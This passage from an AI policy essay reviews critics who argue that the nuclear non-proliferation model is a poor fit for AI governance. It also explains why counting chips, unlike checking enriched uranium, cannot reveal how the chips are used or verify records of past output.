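The critics' objections are broader. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, write that treating AI as an existential threat on the scale of nuclear weapons is "distorting the conversation about regulation". Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear framework raises expectations too high and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards give confidence that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, but doubts that the model suits AI. Critics often have such doubts because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy.

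An inspector can learn less about intended use from an AI chip than from fissile material, because AI has so many uses. Uranium enriched to 93 percent has few civil uses, so an inspector who finds it in an undeclared place can infer much about its owner's intentions. An H100 used to train a banned model is identical to one used to forecast the weather. Even a perfect count of chips would therefore not show what they are used for, which is the central question of an AI agreement, and Baker concedes that nuclear verification has no obvious analogue for checking what computers are doing. He also notes that governments accepted nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of the danger, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative when he wrote.

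Most of this criticism concerns institutions and AI regulation in general, and it does little to undermine the narrower use of nuclear experience in counting chips. Subtracting uses and losses from production works for any stock, and so does the arithmetic of shared production lines. Baker's optimism is harder to apply to past output. He bases it partly on the good record of the stronger rules the IAEA adopted after Iraq, which include environmental sampling. Swab samples also exposed North Korea's false declaration. Chip inspectors could still use tips from intelligence agencies, another part of the stronger system, but they would have no equivalent of swab samples for checking the owner's records.
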